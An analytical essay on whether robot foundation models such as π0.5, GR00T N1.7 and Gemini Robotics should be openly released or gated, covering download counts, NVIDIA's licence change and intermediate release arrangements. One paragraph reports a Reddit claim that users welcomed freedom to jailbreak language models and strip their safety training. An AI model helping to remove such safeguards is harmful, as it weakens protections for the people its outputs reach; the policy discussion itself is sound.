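Hugging Face counts a public model's downloads over the past month. It also counts the fine-tuned versions whose uploaders named that model as their starting point.

| Model and measure | Earlier count | Later count |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5, downloads in a month | 1,725 (January 2026) | 21,342 (22 August 2026) |
| π0.5, fine-tuned versions | 1 (January 2026) | 328 (22 August 2026) |
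| GR00T N1.7, fine-tuned versions | 22 (9 June 2026) | 83 (28 July 2026) |

The π0.5 figures come from two copies of the LeRobot page and leave out downloads made directly from Physical Intelligence. Downloads grew twelvefold in seven or eight months. Some of that increase probably reflects growth across robotics, which NVIDIA said in January was the fastest-growing category on Hugging Face. GR00T N1 had 2,534 downloads in a month soon after its release in 2025, according to NVIDIA's page for the model.

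Google reports more than 100 testers across its robotics work, and π0.5 has 328 public versions. These figures count different things, so they don't show that openness leads to about three times as much adoption. One tester may be a large company that trains dozens of checkpoints, and one public version may be a student's small project.

Some public versions are barely usable. *Fine-tuned on cube_to_bowl_5* is a version of N1.7 trained for only 100 steps on five recordings. Its developer describes it as a smoke test, a quick check that the software runs. It had one download in the month before the count. The robocurve checkpoint was a more serious attempt and had 139 downloads, but its developer had not tested it on a real robot.

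Download counts can also overstate use. *GR00T-N1.7-G1-AppleToPlate*, a checkpoint andrewc76 published for a Unitree humanoid, downloads Cosmos Reason2 again each time it loads, so one robot can add many downloads to that model's total. The counts can understate use too, because Hugging Face doesn't track downloads of wsagi's model, and a checkpoint that stays inside a factory is never counted.

N1.7 had also been public for only 102 days when it reached 83 versions, whereas Physical Intelligence released π0.5 in September 2025. Even a comparison that accounted for age and quality would not measure how many robots are at work.

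The customers each company names are a better guide to actual use, and by that measure the gap looks much smaller. Docca reports that Foxconn is applying GR00T 2 to server manufacturing, Siemens is evaluating it and Nexuni is testing it on laundry. Google can point to humanoids assembling components with Gemini Robotics 2.5 at several Mercedes-Benz factories. Neither company says how many robots are involved, and both choose which customers to mention. But the gated model may well be used for as much factory work as the open one.

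### Why NVIDIA loosened its licence

NVIDIA had added its guardrail clause by April 2025 but left it out of the NVIDIA Open Model Agreement, released in April 2026. The Linux Foundation's OpenMDW licence, which NVIDIA chose in May for future GR00T models, also has no such clause. If the clause had been driving users away, that would suggest that even a mild safety condition can substantially reduce adoption.

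The official reasons were simplicity and speed. The Linux Foundation said that organisations wanted alternatives to restrictive terms and fragmented legal frameworks. Many open models carried either software licences that didn't suit AI or custom licences that limited use, whereas OpenMDW covers a model's weights, code, documentation and data together. Jim Zemlin, the foundation's chief executive, said this would give organisations more confidence to deploy open models. Kari Briski of NVIDIA argued that broad access speeds up breakthroughs. In the announcement, neither mentioned the guardrail clause.

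Robot developers had asked NVIDIA about other problems. park10 wanted to use GR00T commercially, the research team wanted to share its reports with a company, and hrayo712 couldn't tell which licence applied to N1.7. NVIDIA announced that N1.7 removed "the licensing barrier" to deployment, but the model still carried the guardrail clause, so NVIDIA meant the ban on commercial use.

Some users of language models did welcome the end of the clause. On Reddit, __JockY__ posted an AI-written comparison of the old and new licences for Nemotron, NVIDIA's family of language models. According to the post, the old clause had made it risky to jailbreak a model or to undo much of its safety training. People tired of a chatbot's refusals have reason to want that freedom, but integrators have less, because a VLA that outputs only movement can't refuse in words.

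NVIDIA's interest in selling processors is another possible explanation, since each new GR00T user may need one. According to OpenRAL's *rskill gr00t n17 libero*, N1.7 with its vision-language part won't fit on a graphics card with 8 GB of memory unless the user compresses the model. But NVIDIA was already selling processors when it added the clause, so this motive can't explain why it changed its mind.

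The timing fits a company-wide decision better. NVIDIA announced OpenMDW for four model families at once, and by August it had released a language model under the new terms (*nemotron 3.5 lightning*, 2026). Competition between countries may also have played a part, since in December NVIDIA presented its latest open models as advancing American technology leadership. A developer that wants its models to become the standard has good reason to avoid terms that other companies' lawyers must study.

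The change is therefore good evidence that NVIDIA saw little value in the clause, but weak evidence that integrators rejected it. All 83 public versions of N1.7 appeared while the clause applied to it. Between 9 June and 28 July their number grew by about 37 a month, not far below the average of 40 to 50 for π0.5, which has no such clause. This comparison is crude, but it gives no sign that the clause deterred many people. Integrators might react differently to a condition that required substantial work, such as 150 hazard trials for every checkpoint.

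### Does a gate send careless integrators elsewhere?

Critics of gating can argue that it protects people only if integrators have no good alternative. If an open model is nearly as good, integrators that dislike the provider's questions will download it instead, and careless integrators are the most likely to do so.

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose 100 integrators each want to build a robot cell. Eighty are careful, and each has a 1% chance of a serious accident in a year. The other 20 are careless, and each has a 10% chance. If they all used the same open model, the expected number of serious accidents would be 0.8 + 2.0 = 2.8 a year.

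Now suppose the provider gates the model, and its checks halve the risk for everyone who accepts them.

- If all 100 integrators accept, the total falls to 1.4.
- If the careless 20 switch to an equally safe open model, the total is 0.4 + 2.0 = 2.4, so the gate has prevented only one accident in seven.
- If accidents are a fifth more common with the open model, the total returns to 2.8, and the gate has achieved nothing.

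The last case could arise if the open model is clumsier than the gated one, since a more skilful robot bumps into fewer things. But some careless integrators may abandon their projects when they are denied access, which would prevent accidents but also mean fewer useful robots.

Much therefore depends on why careless integrators would leave. They may not mind uploading recordings, and might prefer a service that saves them from setting up a training computer. A gate with quick approval and automatic tests could keep many of them, but a waitlist of unknown length would lose those with delivery dates, who will choose whatever model is available. A provider that wants to make careless customers safer should worry as much about approving them too slowly as about approving them too easily.

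The argument also requires the open model to be nearly as good as the gated one, and the published figures don't show whether it is. In its model card, Google DeepMind compares On-Device 2 only with its predecessor. Google reports that Gemini Robotics 2.5 has a success rate 30–100% higher than the previous version's and works 20–30% faster. NVIDIA says that GR00T 2 ranks among the top three models on four public benchmarks. The closest to a direct comparison is Google's 2025 test, in which On-Device beat the best earlier model that could run on a robot by about 15 percentage points. Both sides have released better models since then.

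Comparing the headline numbers would be misleading. GR00T 2 reached 95% on tasks that NVIDIA selected because the model learned them well, while On-Device 2 reached 53.3% on a small arm it had never controlled. A fair test would give both models the packing cell's two arms, the same 100 recordings and the same parts. Reliably detecting a ten-point gap would again take about 24 hours of robot time. A trusted tester could run this test if its agreement with Google allowed it to publish the result.

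Open models already compete with On-Device in factories with poor networks, because they also run locally. According to Infobae, GR00T 2 Turbo, the smaller version that NVIDIA promised for December, takes 124 milliseconds per prediction on a computer inside a humanoid. It served popcorn in all 48 trials. The humanoid succeeded in fewer than half of its attempts to wipe up a liquid with a towel under its foot, and the researchers admit that GR00T 2 sometimes misses small errors, such as a screw that is only half turned. These limits matter for fine assembly, but probably less for putting brackets in a carton.

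Google could reply that gating still protects its most capable model, Gemini Robotics 2.5, which runs only on Google's servers and only for partners, so careless or malicious integrators cannot download it. This is convincing as long as Google keeps a clear lead. Once an open model catches up, gating protects Google's business more than the people working with the robots.

Google could also reply that gates set a norm. Physical Intelligence and Generalist both opened waitlists for their newest models in October 2026, which gives this some support. But companies also have commercial reasons to keep valuable weights on their own servers, and NVIDIA has moved in the other direction. Customers could do more to establish a norm. If factories refused to accept any cell without a record of hazard tests, integrators would have to run the tests whichever model they chose, and careless integrators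 would gain nothing by switching models.

### Arrangements between open and gated

Providers don't have to choose between Google's waitlist and an unconditional download.

| Arrangement | Costs it removes | Costs that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Staged opening | Nearly all, once the weights are public | Delay and uploads until then |
| Open weights with a certified safety layer | Refusals, uploads and most barriers to research | Dependence on the hardware supplier |
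| Access for outside researchers | Most barriers to reproduction and safety research, for those admitted | Delay, uploads and dependence for integrators |
| Download after registration | Nearly all | A login that can fail, and the provider's power to refuse later downloads |

Staged release works best when the provider commits to a date or condition for opening the model. NVIDIA announced GR00T 2 on 9 November, when Foxconn was already using it, and promised to publish the weights in December. Selected companies therefore seem to have had a head start, but everyone else knew roughly how long they would wait. Google has opened its planner but kept its VLAs gated, without saying what would lead it to open them.

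Google could publish the weights of each On-Device model when it launches the next one. On-Device 2 adapts to unfamiliar robots so much better than the 2025 model that releasing the older one now would lose Google little business. It would probably add little danger, since π0.5 and N1.7 are already public. Researchers could then measure how much of Google's safety training survives fine-tuning. The main drawbacks are that Google could never take the weights back and that the new model might share a flaw with the old one, although that is also a good reason to let outsiders look for flaws.

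Open weights could also be combined with certified protection in the hardware. NVIDIA advertises its IGX Thor industrial computer as supporting functional safety, so an integrator could run a public model on equipment designed for safety functions. The model itself would remain uncertified, but the factory's recordings would never leave the building. This arrangement would replace the provider's collision checks much better than its checks for semantic hazards, because certified controls can't recognise a hazardous object such as a box cutter.

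Researcher access would be the easiest change for Google to make, because a few dozen laboratories could do much of the missing safety work. They would need to be able to fine-tune the VLA, read its internal signals and publish their findings without Google's approval. Google could keep the weights on its own servers and run the researchers' code there. This would not help integrators on the waitlist, but it might show whether making them wait improves safety.

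The lightest form of gating is registration before download, which NVIDIA already requires for Cosmos Reason2. Some users voluntarily gate their own releases the same way, as andrewc76 did with a fine-tuned version of GR00T.

Software that loads models could add a check with little extra work. OpenRAL's loader blocks the non-commercial GR00T models in commercial deployments unless the user changes a setting. A similar loader could refuse any checkpoint that has no record of hazard tests on that exact version. Anyone could override the check or invent a record, but the packing cell's integrator could no longer skip the tests by forgetting them.
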